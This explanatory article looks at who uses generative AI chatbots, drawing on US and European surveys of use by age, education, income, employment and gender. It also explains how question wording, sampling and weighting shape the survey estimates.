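# Who uses generative AI chatbots: age, education and occupation in usage surveys, and what they imply for studies of AI users

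## What surveys of AI use measure

Generative AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, are programs that answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT opened to the public in 2022, and since 2023 pollsters, economists and statistical offices have been asking people whether they use it or its rivals. In these surveys, users are younger than the general population, have spent longer in education and more often hold office or professional jobs, though the differences keep shifting as more people take up the tools. These differences show whom the technology reaches, and they mean that findings from studies that recruit chatbot users may not hold for everyone else.

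*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites a review of sixteen surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. Estimates differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count people. If two employees in a hundred use a chatbot, the company may call itself an adopter, while a survey of its staff would find that 2 percent use one. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in the questions asked and in who answers them.

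### What counts as use

Surveys of AI use differ in which tools they count. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked adults in February 2026 about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, covers more tools. Its respondents first read that generative AI creates text, images, audio or video from a prompt, and then see ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples (Bick, Blandin and colleagues 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Someone who uses only Midjourney is a user in this survey but, strictly, not in Pew's. Bick and colleagues named products because they thought some people would know the brands better than the concept. Goldschlag (2026) writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the typical respondent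 may not understand a technical definition, and that a vague one can include too much or too little.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change survey results. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about AI in any business function. According to Goldschlag, the share of firms answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) also attributes conflicting results for the United States and Europe to question wording. Surveys of workers had found more AI use in the United States, while surveys of firms had found more in Europe, apparently because the European firm survey asked broader questions.

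Surveys also differ in the period they ask about. The broadest wording is "Have you ever used", which Pew used in 2024 before changing to "Do you ever use" in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back is a user under the first wording but probably not under the second. Other surveys specify a period. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly tracker from a research group that follows AI trends, covers the past 7 days, and *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) has a question about the past 30. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) separately measures ever using generative AI for any purpose, ever using it for one's job, using it in the past week, and minutes of use per day. The choice affects how many people count as users. Among American workers in November 2025, according to Allen, less than a third of those who used generative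 AI at work used it daily.

Surveys differ even in how they define daily use. Pew's option "about once a day" describes a habit, whereas the Real-Time Population Survey has a category for use every day last week. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day but never at weekends fits Pew's option but, read literally, not the second survey's category. Epoch AI's top category is "5 or more days", which groups that person with people who use a chatbot all week.

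Surveys define use for work differently. Bick and colleagues ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job, and ask everyone whether they use it outside a job. Epoch AI counts anything done to earn money as work, including informal and freelance work. A figure for use at work is normally a share of workers, so it cannot be compared directly with a share of adults. If 40 percent of workers use a chatbot at work and 60 percent of adults have a job, then 24 percent of adults use one at work.

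None of these questions capture use that people don't notice. Generative AI is now built into word processors, search engines and office software, where it finishes sentences or summarises results without being asked. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound for this reason, and *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, likewise counts only the tools that workers are aware of. The gap is much larger for AI in the widest sense. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reports a Gallup survey from late 2024 in which 36 percent of US adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. When Gallup listed six kinds of product, including weather apps, navigation apps and streaming services, 99 percent had used at least one. The 99 percent figure has little bearing on chatbot use, but it shows how much estimates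 depend on whether the respondent or the researcher decides what counts as AI.

Chatbot use is easier to measure than AI use in general, since people who type a question into ChatGPT know they are using it. But surveys differ on what counts as a chatbot. Pew names Copilot as one, while Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts Microsoft Copilot under "embedded products". Pew asks separately about AI summaries in search results, and *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* instructed respondents to leave them out. People who spend the day in office software presumably have more unnoticed AI use than people who do not, so a survey may understate the difference between occupations as well as total use.

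The order of questions matters too. In August 2025 Bick, Blandin and Deming randomly split respondents into two groups. They asked the first group whether they had heard of generative AI, and then asked only those who had whether they used it. They asked the second group about use directly. In the first group 79.6 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent in the second, and reported use was also lower in the first group. One possible explanation is that some people say they have never heard of something to avoid further questions about it. Based on this test, the economists raised their 2024 estimates by five or six percentage points. Pew's 2024 question on chatbots also went only to people who had heard of them. Between 2024 and 2026 Pew made two changes that probably have opposite effects on its estimates. One removed people who had tried a chatbot once, and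 the other added people whom the screening question had excluded.

People report fairly reliably whether they used a chatbot at all, but much less reliably what they use it for. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students received ChatGPT accounts, so their answers could be compared with the account records. Permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 66 percentage points according to the records and by 61 according to the students' answers. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who bring personal questions to chatbots, participants described their habits and then shared their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named the role they gave the chatbot most often.

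### Who answers

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Pew's method, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), is a standard example. Pew draws households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population, and mails each a letter and a small payment. It asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, rather than whoever is most eager. Those who agree join a panel and answer surveys from time to time, nearly all online and a few by telephone.

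Researchers can know each person's chance of being invited to a survey without knowing their chance of answering it. For the February 2026 survey, 12 percent of those approached had answered a recruitment survey, 74 percent of the people then invited to the panel had agreed to join, 40 percent of those who joined were still active, and 87 percent of the members sampled for that survey replied. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 3 percent.

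An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online studies, usually for pay. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits from a panel of about 15 million members run by the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers pay $5.50 for each completed survey, of which the member receives between 30 and 50 percent. Qualtrics can target invitations so that the sample has roughly the right mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics, but it can only draw on people who chose to join. Prolific, which many academic researchers use, also runs an opt-in panel.

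Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three probability-panel samples and three opt-in samples, all surveyed in 2021, with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. The probability panels differed from the benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the past week by 12 points, which is a problem for studies of occupation. The probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that people who agree to join such panels are more civic-minded than people who do not. An opt-in panel can still be fairly accurate. Bick and colleagues find that theirs closely matches official figures on hours and earnings, and that its estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with one from a survey of randomly selected addresses.

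Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on known traits. In the 2024 rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, people aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7 percent of respondents and 15.0 percent of the population the survey covers. If age were the only trait adjusted for, each of them would count as 15.0 ÷ 11.7, or about 1.28 people, and everyone else as about 0.96. The actual weights also adjust for sex, schooling, income, region, occupation and other traits, using 295 categories in all.

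Weighting reduces precision somewhat. Epoch AI calculates an "effective" sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. With the two weights above, 1,000 respondents give an effective sample size of about 990. This loss is trivial, but it grows as the weights become more unequal. Breaking results into subgroups reduces precision more. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the margin of error was 1.6 percentage points for all adults and 4.3 for those under 30.

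The larger limit is that weighting can adjust only for measured traits. Giving young respondents more weight does not make them more like the young people who never signed up. If the under-25s on a paid online panel are more comfortable with new software than other under-25s, counting each of them as 1.28 people makes the estimate of AI use worse. Pew weights on how often people go online, which is more closely related to AI use, but weights for age and education alone cannot correct a sample that is skewed on AI use itself.

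### Adoption rate and user profile

Two numbers are easy to confuse. The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses the tools, for example the share of people under 30 who use a chatbot. The user profile is the make-up of the users themselves, for example the share of chatbot users who are under 30. A simple formula links them:

a group's share of users = (its adoption rate × its share of the population) ÷ the overall adoption rate

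In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 200 are under 30. If 80 percent of them and 40 percent of the older adults use a chatbot, there are 160 users under 30 and 320 who are 30 or over, so 48 percent of all adults are users. Adults under 30 are twice as likely as older adults to use a chatbot, but they make up one third of users.

The profile of users can also change while a group's behaviour stays the same. If the rate of use among older people in the same country rises to 60 percent and the rate among the young stays at 80 percent, the young share falls to a quarter of the 640 users.

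A group's share of users divided by its share of the population equals its adoption rate divided by the overall rate. Because no group's adoption rate can exceed 100 percent, a group can be at most twice as common among users as in the population when half of all adults use chatbots, and at most 1.25 times as common when 80 percent do. As adoption rises, the profile of users moves closer to that of the adult population. This applies separately to each definition of use, so daily users can remain unrepresentative long after the people who have ever tried a chatbot have come to resemble the population.

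All the terms in the formula must refer to the same population. The Real-Time Population Survey stops at age 64 and Pew's surveys do not, so combining a group's rate from one with the overall rate from the other will give a wrong profile.

### Studies of AI users

Studies of AI users recruit chatbot users to learn about their behaviour, attitudes or outcomes. Trust is a common subject. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), on ways to flag doubtful answers, includes questions on how often chatbots gave people false answers in the past month and how confident people are that they can judge accuracy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is about when people follow an AI adviser. Other studies look at emotional reliance, or at whether people check a chatbot's answers before acting on them.

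The make-up of a sample can distort a study's results even if every participant answers truthfully. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of users in professional jobs check a chatbot's output and 30 percent of other users do. If a third of all users are professionals, the true figure is 40 percent, but a researcher whose sample is four-fifths professionals will report 54 percent. The mix would not matter if both groups checked equally often. A skewed sample biases the result only if the traits on which it is skewed are related to what the study measures.

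Pew asked only chatbot users about emotional support and companionship, and published the answers both as shares of users and as shares of adults. If 40 percent of adults use chatbots and 30 percent of those users turn to one for comfort, then 12 percent of adults do. A headline that gives the 30 percent figure without the words "of users" would more than double the share of adults.

The hardest problem is selection on use, the distortion that arises when people take part in a study partly because they use AI, or use it a lot. People tend to stop using a chatbot that has misled or bored them, and those who remain have had better results with it or mind its mistakes less. A survey of trust among current users therefore leaves out people who stopped because they did not trust the chatbot, and a sample with many daily users is skewed further toward people who trust it.

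## Population surveys in the United States: age, education and employment

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49 percent said they do. The rate was 66 percent at ages 18 to 29, 61 percent at 30 to 49, 42 percent at 50 to 64 and 23 percent at 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues describe people in their thirties and forties as now on a par with younger adults. The 5-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unclear which group uses chatbots more.

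### ChatGPT use by age since 2023

Pew first asked about chatbots in general in 2024, but it has asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023. The table gives Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share of each age group who use ChatGPT. The last two columns compare the youngest group with the oldest.

| Fieldwork | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
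| July 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 | about 8 |
| February–March 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 | about 7 |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 | about 6 |
| February 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 | about 3 |

Between 2023 and 2026, use rose from 33% to 61% among adults under 30 and from 4% to 19% among those 65 and over. The gap between the two groups grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to a peak of 48 in 2025, then narrowed to 42 in 2026. The ratio between their rates fell from about 8 to 1 in 2023 to about 3 to 1 in 2026.

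Only the ratio between groups' usage rates matters for the user profile. If every group's rate doubled, the gap in percentage points would double too, but the mix of users would stay the same. The gap in points is more useful for deciding, for example, whether a public service can assume that its clients have used a chatbot. Ratios also depend on whether one counts users or non-users. In 2023, people aged 65 and over were 1.4 times as likely as people under 30 not to use ChatGPT (96 percent against 67 percent). By 2026 they were twice as likely (81 percent against 39 percent). The same survey figures can therefore show the age divide narrowing if one compares users and widening if one compares non-users.

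The 2023 ratio is also imprecise. Pew rounds to whole numbers, so the 4 percent for the oldest group could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 percent, which puts the ratio between about 7 and nearly 10 before accounting for sampling error.

Pew's change of wording complicates the last row. Through 2025, Pew asked its ChatGPT question, like its 2024 question on chatbots, only of people who had heard of the product. In 2026 it instead showed all respondents the names of several chatbots and asked which they ever use. The earlier restriction excluded 27 percent of adults in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025, probably including far more older people than young ones. Even in 2026, 30 percent of people 65 and over had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 5 percent of people under 30.

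Screening on awareness lowers reported use, so dropping the screen should have raised the measured rate most among older people. Asking about present use should have lowered the rate most among groups where many people had tried ChatGPT and stopped using it, and under-30s were the most likely to have tried it. Both changes would narrow the age gap even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

The best evidence therefore comes from 2023 to 2025, when the question's wording stayed the same. Over that period the gap widened from 29 to 48 points, while the ratio fell from about 8 to about 6. The new question probably explains part of the further fall to 3 within a single year. Part of that fall is probably also real, since the share of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots fell from 28 percent in August 2024 to 13 percent in February 2026.

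### The age profile of users

Turning these rates into a user profile requires the size of each age group. According to census figures, roughly 20 percent of American adults are 18 to 29, 33 percent are 30 to 49, 24 percent are 50 to 64 and 23 percent are 65 and over. Of every 100 adults, 20 are under 30, and at a rate of 66 percent, about 13 of them use chatbots. The same calculation gives about 20 users aged 30 to 49, 10 aged 50 to 64 and 5 aged 65 and over, for a total of just under 49. Adults under 30 make up 27 percent of these users.

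The total matches Pew's published rate, and estimates using the same age shares are within a percentage point of Pew's overall figure for ChatGPT in every year, so the rough split is good enough here. Moving one adult in a hundred from the oldest group to the youngest would change the 27 percent by about a percentage point. The table shows the calculation for several groups.

| Group | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
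|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 20% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| ChatGPT users, July 2023 | 38% | 39% | 18% | 5% |
| ChatGPT users, February 2026 | 28% | 42% | 20% | 10% |
| Users of any chatbot, February 2026 | 27% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| Daily chatbot users, February 2026 | 26% | 48% | 19% | 7% |
| People who use no chatbot, February 2026 | 13% | 25% | 27% | 35% |

Adults under 30 made up 38 percent of ChatGPT users in 2023, nearly twice their share of all adults. By 2026 they made up 28 percent, and the share aged 50 or over had risen from 23 to 30 percent. If users are spread evenly across ages 30 to 49, their median age rose from about 36 to about 41, compared with about 48 for all adults.

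The share of under-30s using chatbots rose throughout, but they accounted for only about 22 percent of the net increase in users between 2023 and 2026, while people aged 50 and over accounted for about 35 percent. A researcher who copied the age mix of a representative 2023 sample of users would now recruit too many young people.

About a third of chatbot users are 50 or over. The 30-to-49 age group has the most users, partly because it is the largest and partly because its adoption rate has nearly caught up with that of younger people.

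Daily users are more concentrated in middle age than users overall. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) gives daily rates of 31 percent at 18 to 29, 34 percent at 30 to 49, 19 percent at 50 to 64 and 7 percent at 65 and over. Dividing these by the rates for any use gives the share of users in each group who are daily users, which is 47 percent under 30, 56 percent at 30 to 49, 45 percent at 50 to 64 and 30 percent at 65 and over. A study that admits only daily users will therefore exclude most older users without raising the share of young ones, and nearly half of its participants should be in their thirties and forties.

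The age mix of a sample can affect some outcomes considerably. According to Gottfried and colleagues, one in five adults under 30 turns to chatbots for emotional support, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49. Among chatbot users, the shares are about 30 percent of those under 30, 16 percent of those aged 30 to 49, and 20 percent overall. A sample of users in which 60 percent were under 30 would give about 24 or 25 percent.

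### How an upper age limit changes the total

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents results from the Real-Time Population Survey, puts use of generative AI at 60.8 percent in August 2026, about 12 points above Pew's figure from February. The Real-Time Population Survey excludes people over 64. Removing the oldest group from Pew's data leaves about 43 users for every 77 adults, or 56 percent, so the age limit accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

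The published figures are not enough to separate the possible causes of the remaining 4 or 5 points. The Harvard figure is six months newer, counts any generative AI, including image generators, and comes from an opt-in panel. Differences of this size between two careful surveys are ordinary, and neither figure is wrong. Pew's figure is the better starting point for describing all adults. Researchers studying people of working age could use either, after dropping people over 64 from Pew's.

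### Education, income and race

Pew's 2026 tables report chatbot use by family income but not by education. Forty-one percent of adults in lower-income families use chatbots, compared with 49 percent in middle-income families and 66 percent in upper-income families. The gap between the middle and upper tiers is about twice the gap between the lower and middle tiers, and the upper-income rate equals that of adults under 30. Pew adjusts each family's income for household size and local prices and compares it with the median of its panel, about $77,800. For a household of three, the middle tier runs from about $51,900 to $155,600.

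Chatbot use also differs by race, with 70 percent of Asian adults (English speakers only) using chatbots, compared with 46 to 49 percent of White, Hispanic and Black adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that this pattern persists when they account for gender, age, income and education. Use is nearly the same across parties, at 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats, counting those who lean toward each party.

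The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, conducted from 16 to 25 June 2025, recorded AI use by education and income. *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), by USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government statistics, reports the results. Use rose with education, from 29.6 percent among people who had not finished high school to 46.1 percent among those with a high school diploma or equivalent and 55.8 percent among those with some college education. It also rose with income, from 40.2 percent in households earning less than $25,000 a year to 76.7 percent in those earning $150,000 or more.

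These figures describe households. Respondents reported whether they or anyone else at home had used AI at least once in the past two months, and 57 percent said yes. USAFacts says that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, which is a larger claim. If two adults live together and each independently has a 35 percent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.65, or about 58 percent.

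The household question probably exaggerates the effect of income, because high-income households more often contain two or more earning adults and so have more chances to include a user. It should also flatten differences by age, because older people who don't use AI are counted if someone younger in their household does. The results only partly fit this. USAFacts notes that between 28 and 38 percent of every age group reported household use of AI to find facts, a much narrower range than Pew's. But in the same survey, household use for brainstorming was 36.1 percent at ages 25 to 39 and 7.4 percent at 65 and over, and living with younger people should have narrowed that gap too. Rates for finding facts may also be similar across ages because older people encounter AI mainly through search engines, where it supplies facts without anyone opening a chatbot.

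NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asks people about their own AI use through AmeriSpeak, its probability panel. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which draws on polls from April, August and November 2025, shows use increasing with each level of education. *How are Americans using AI*, an essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, used the same panel and also found more use among people with more schooling. Fifty-seven percent of its respondents used AI for personal purposes, and 40 percent said their use had increased over the past year. The match with the Census figure is a coincidence, since Brookings counted individuals and the Census Bureau counted people in households with a user.

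The education gap may be closing. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Wave Two* compared its April and August polls and found the biggest gains, both in personal use and at work, among groups with less education. The evidence is thin because the samples were small. About 1,245 adults answered in April and 1,121 in August, and an education group of 300 people would have a margin of error of about 6 points in each poll. Gains by a group that starts from a low base can also shrink the ratio between groups while the gap in percentage points stays as wide as before, as happened with age.

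### Employment

Fifty-nine percent of the adults in Pew's survey worked for pay, and 60 percent of those workers used a chatbot for some purpose. Together with the overall rate of 49 percent, these figures imply that about a third of adults without paid work used one, and that workers make up about 72 percent of chatbot users, compared with 59 percent of adults. In the Census survey of June 2025, household use was also higher for employed respondents, at 66.7 percent, than for those whom USAFacts calls unemployed, at 44.1 percent. The latter group presumably includes retired people.

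Much of this difference reflects age. Retired people are 22 percent of adults in Pew's survey and more than half of those without paid work. If they used chatbots at the same rate as people aged 65 and over, 23 percent, the rate among other adults without paid work would be about 47 percent. These other adults are job seekers, people at home with children, students and people whose disability keeps them from working. The estimate is rough because it combines several rounded figures, but it suggests that having a job is associated with a difference of perhaps 13 points, rather than the 27 points in the raw comparison.

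By this estimate, studies that recruit only workers, or that recruit through employers, miss more than a quarter of chatbot users. People without jobs also use chatbots for different things, since they have no work tasks. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson 2026) reports a higher rate of use among them than Pew's figures imply. Its Elon University poll of 14 to 18 May 2026 found that 49 percent of non-working adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the past week. All of that poll's rates are high, however, more because of how it measured use than because of employment.

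### Regular use

About half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey use chatbots daily. Of all adults, 4 percent say they use them almost constantly, 12 percent several times a day and 8 percent about once a day, a total of 24 percent. Another 10 percent use them several times a week, and 15 percent less often.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked a similar question two weeks later and got a much lower figure. They surveyed 2,021 adults in early March 2026 through KnowledgePanel, a probability panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses. According to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), 50 percent had used an AI service in the past week. The questionnaire and results that Ipsos published show that 34 percent of those users had used one on a single day, 49 percent on two to five days and 16 percent on six or seven. The last group made up 8 percent of all adults,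 a third of Pew's daily figure.

Most of this gap could arise because Pew asked about a habit, while Epoch AI's March poll counted days in a particular week. The March poll put people who used a chatbot on all five working days in the same band, two to five days, as people who used it on only two. Researchers who screen for "daily users" will recruit a broader group with a question like Pew's than with one like Epoch AI's.

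As many people reported using AI services in a single week in March as told Pew in February that they ever use a chatbot. This is partly because the Epoch AI and Ipsos survey listed Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, which people also encounter in search pages, office software and messaging apps. Epoch AI therefore asked how people had used these services. Among those who reported using Gemini, 47 percent had seen an AI-generated answer in Google search results, and 39 percent had typed a question into Gemini itself. Among Copilot users, 61 percent had used it inside another Microsoft product, and 42 percent had gone to it directly. Although people could give more than one answer, some weekly users clearly had not opened a chatbot that week.

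Most people who had used AI in the past week used it lightly. When asked about the day they used it most, 62 percent said they had done one or two quick tasks, and 6 percent said they had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day. These heavy users were about 3 percent of all adults.

Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. If that is right, near-daily users were probably more like adults in general by the end of the summer, and a study of heavy users carried out in spring may not describe them well.

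Some later polls changed the sample or the wording, so they do not continue the series. In July, Ipsos surveyed only employed adults, 1,103 in total (Ipsos, 2026), so the results do not represent all adults. The poll of 9 to 11 October, with 2,015 adults, was the first of a monthly tracker with new wording. Epoch AI changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and made "5 or more days" the top category for days of use, where the earlier scale had a separate category for six or seven. It also replaced separate questions about who paid for each service with a single question, and told respondents at the start that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

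The new top category includes people who use AI on five days, so it will be larger than the old one even if nobody's habits changed, and the October results cannot show whether the rise Edelman found continued. Epoch AI cautions that the wording may affect the answers. The October poll also listed a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it, which guards against people who tick boxes at random.

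Two other polls from spring 2026 found more weekly use than Epoch AI and Ipsos did. The Elon University survey found that 65 percent of adults were weekly users in May, up from 52 percent in early 2025. *AI Usage in America* (2026), from SSRS, a research firm that measures AI use twice a month, also reports 65 percent for May. Both polls cover the same seven named platforms, from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, and this shared format may partly explain why their results agree.

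Growth can explain only a little of the 15-point gap between Epoch AI's March result and the two May polls, which were about ten weeks apart, because the Elon figure took more than a year to rise 13 points. Some of the gap comes from Gemini, for which weekly use was 38 percent in the Elon poll and 21 percent in the Epoch AI poll. People differ on whether reading an AI answer above their search results counts as using Gemini, and small differences in a questionnaire may change many of their answers. Between half and two thirds of adults used AI in a given week in the spring of 2026, and the surveys do not support a narrower estimate.

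### Men and women

By Pew's broad measure, the gender gap has closed. In February 2026, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots, a difference within the margin of error. In August 2024, men had been 11 points ahead. But Park (2026) notes in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men use chatbots more often. Twenty-seven percent of men and 20 percent of women use them daily. If women are 51 percent of adults, they make up about half of all chatbot users and about 44 percent of daily ones.

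Some of the closing of the gap between men and women may come from Pew's change of question. Women are still more likely than men to have heard nothing about chatbots (15 percent against 10 in 2026), so the old screening question probably excluded more women. NORC's polls, which asked how often people used AI, found a smaller change. Between April and November 2025, personal use rose from 55 to 67 percent among men and from 43 to 58 percent among women, which cut the gap from 12 points to 9.

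### People who do not use chatbots

The 51 percent of adults who told Pew they do not use chatbots tend to be much older than users. About 62 percent of them are 50 or over, and more than a third are 65 or over. A third of adults under 30 do not use chatbots either, and they make up about 13 percent of non-users.

Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 percent cited concern about how companies would use their personal information, 45 percent distrust of the answers' accuracy, 29 percent not knowing how to use a chatbot, and 3 percent fear that others would judge them. Most non-users appear to have decided against chatbots, and a smaller group might start if someone showed them how.

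The accuracy figure indicates roughly how much selection on use could distort studies of trust. If 45 percent of non-users avoid chatbots largely because they do not trust the answers, a survey of chatbot users leaves out about 23 percent of all adults for that reason.

Few non-users expect to start using chatbots soon. Forty percent said they were not at all likely to use one in the next 12 months, 27 percent said not too likely, and 12 percent were unsure. About a fifth said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of them started and nobody stopped, adoption would reach about 60 percent by early 2027. People are poor at predicting their own use of new technology, so these answers mainly suggest that most non-users are in no hurry to start.

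None of these surveys covers teenagers. Pew surveys them separately, and its adult panel also leaves out people living in institutions and those who speak neither English nor Spanish. The age limit affects the profile of users more than the other exclusions, because teenagers are numerous and probably use chatbots often. If there were 8 people aged 13 to 17 for every 100 adults, and they used chatbots at the same rate as adults under 30, they would add about 5 users to the 49 among those adults. The share of users under 30 would then rise from 27 to about 34 percent.

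## Age and education patterns in other countries

Generative AI use falls with age and rises with education in European official statistics, as it does in the American surveys, but the age gradient is steeper in Europe. In 2025 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, added generative AI to a yearly survey that national statistical offices carry out. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months. The rate fell steadily with age, from 64 percent at ages 16 to 24 to 7 percent at 65 to 74, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Pew's 2025 ratio for ChatGPT was about 6 to 1, although Pew's oldest group includes people over 74.

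Some of the difference may come from the wording of Eurostat's question. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), about 330,000 people answered in 2025, face to face, by telephone or online. They were asked whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney to create content like text, images, programming code or videos. People who only ask a chatbot for information may not count that as creating content. If older users mostly look things up, the wording lowers their measured rate more than it lowers young people's.

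Use was 49 percent among people with a high level of education, 26 percent among those with a medium level and 22 percent among those with little or none. The lowest group includes pupils of 16 or 17 who have not yet finished school and who use AI a great deal, which makes the gap between the last two groups misleadingly small. Euronews (2026) found in the same data that the highly educated used AI most in every EU country it analysed except Ireland, where people with the least education did. The pupils may also explain this exception.

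Students were the heaviest users in all 25 countries that Euronews compared. Having a job makes much less difference than being a student. In Latvia's 2026 survey, 95.8 percent of school pupils and students used AI, compared with 62.6 percent of employed people and 57.2 percent of unemployed people.

Denmark had the highest rate in the EU, 48 percent, and Romania the lowest, 18 percent. Norway, outside the EU, reached 56 percent. Question wording can explain little of this spread, since every country used the same survey and covered the same ages. Differences in interview method could explain a little more.

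### National results for 2026

Eurostat plans its next update for April 2027, but several countries have already published 2026 figures. *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026), from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that 69 percent of Norwegians aged 16 to 79 use AI, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Among those aged 16 to 24, nine in ten use it. *More Than Half of Czech Republic's Population Uses AI* (Prague Daily News, 2026) reports that more than half of people aged 16 and over in the Czech Republic use AI applications.

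Finland's statistical office, Tilastokeskus, reports in *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026) that 58 percent of people aged 16 to 89 used generative AI, up from 41 percent in 2025. Eurostat's 2025 figure for Finland was higher, at 46 percent, because it excludes people over 74. Use rose from 67 to 85 percent among people aged 16 to 24, and from 4 to just over 10 percent among those aged 75 to 89. Seventy percent of Finns with higher education used generative AI. Men and women in that group used it about equally, but among people with only basic schooling, men used it clearly more than women.

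The most detailed age figures come from Latvia's statistical office (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā*, 2026) and are shares of internet users.

| Age | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| 35–44 | 44.1% | 70.2% |
| 45–54 | 27.0% | 56.1% |
| 55–64 | 12.1% | 36.8% |
| 65–74 | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| All internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% |

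In Latvia, the gap in AI use between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 67 to 73 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, while the ratio of their usage rates fell from about 13 to about 5. American ChatGPT use changed in the same way between 2023 and 2025, but more slowly. Young people also became less overrepresented among Latvia's AI users, with people aged 16 to 24 about twice as common among them as among internet users in 2025 and about 1.6 times as common in 2026. Eurostat updates the survey's questions every year, so new wording could explain part of the rise in use, but probably not the threefold increase among people over 55.

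Counting only internet users overstates AI use among older people. About 78 percent of Latvians aged 65 to 74 are online, so the 18.4 percent of internet users in that group who use AI are about 14 percent of everyone that age. The rate for young people hardly changes because nearly all of them are online.

### Britain

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It wrote to randomly chosen addresses and sent paper questionnaires to some of them, particularly in poor areas and to households where it expected everyone to be over 64, so the sample includes people who are not online. About 21 percent of the adults at the chosen addresses replied.

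In the British sample, 59 percent had used generative AI in the past three months. The rate was at least 75 percent in every age group under 45, then fell to 18 percent at ages 75 to 84 and 8 percent at 85 and over. As in Pew's 2026 figures, people in their thirties and early forties used it at close to the same rate as the youngest adults. By education, use was 75 percent among people with a degree, 48 percent among those with another qualification and 19 percent among those with none. Britons without qualifications are probably older on average, which would widen the education gap. Eurostat's lowest education group includes teenagers, which narrows the gap in its data.

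DSIT asked everyone about five types of AI without first checking whether they had heard of them. It counted three types as generative: programs that produce text or speech; tools that make images, video or music; and workplace systems that act on their own. The first type, which includes ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, accounts for most of the total, as 56 percent of adults had used it. DSIT did not count voice assistants such as Siri, which would have raised the total because 54 percent of adults had used one.

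*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports a similar figure, 54 percent. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over between September and November 2025, through online panels and face-to-face interviews. Use was 79 percent among people aged 16 to 24 and 74 percent among those aged 25 to 34.

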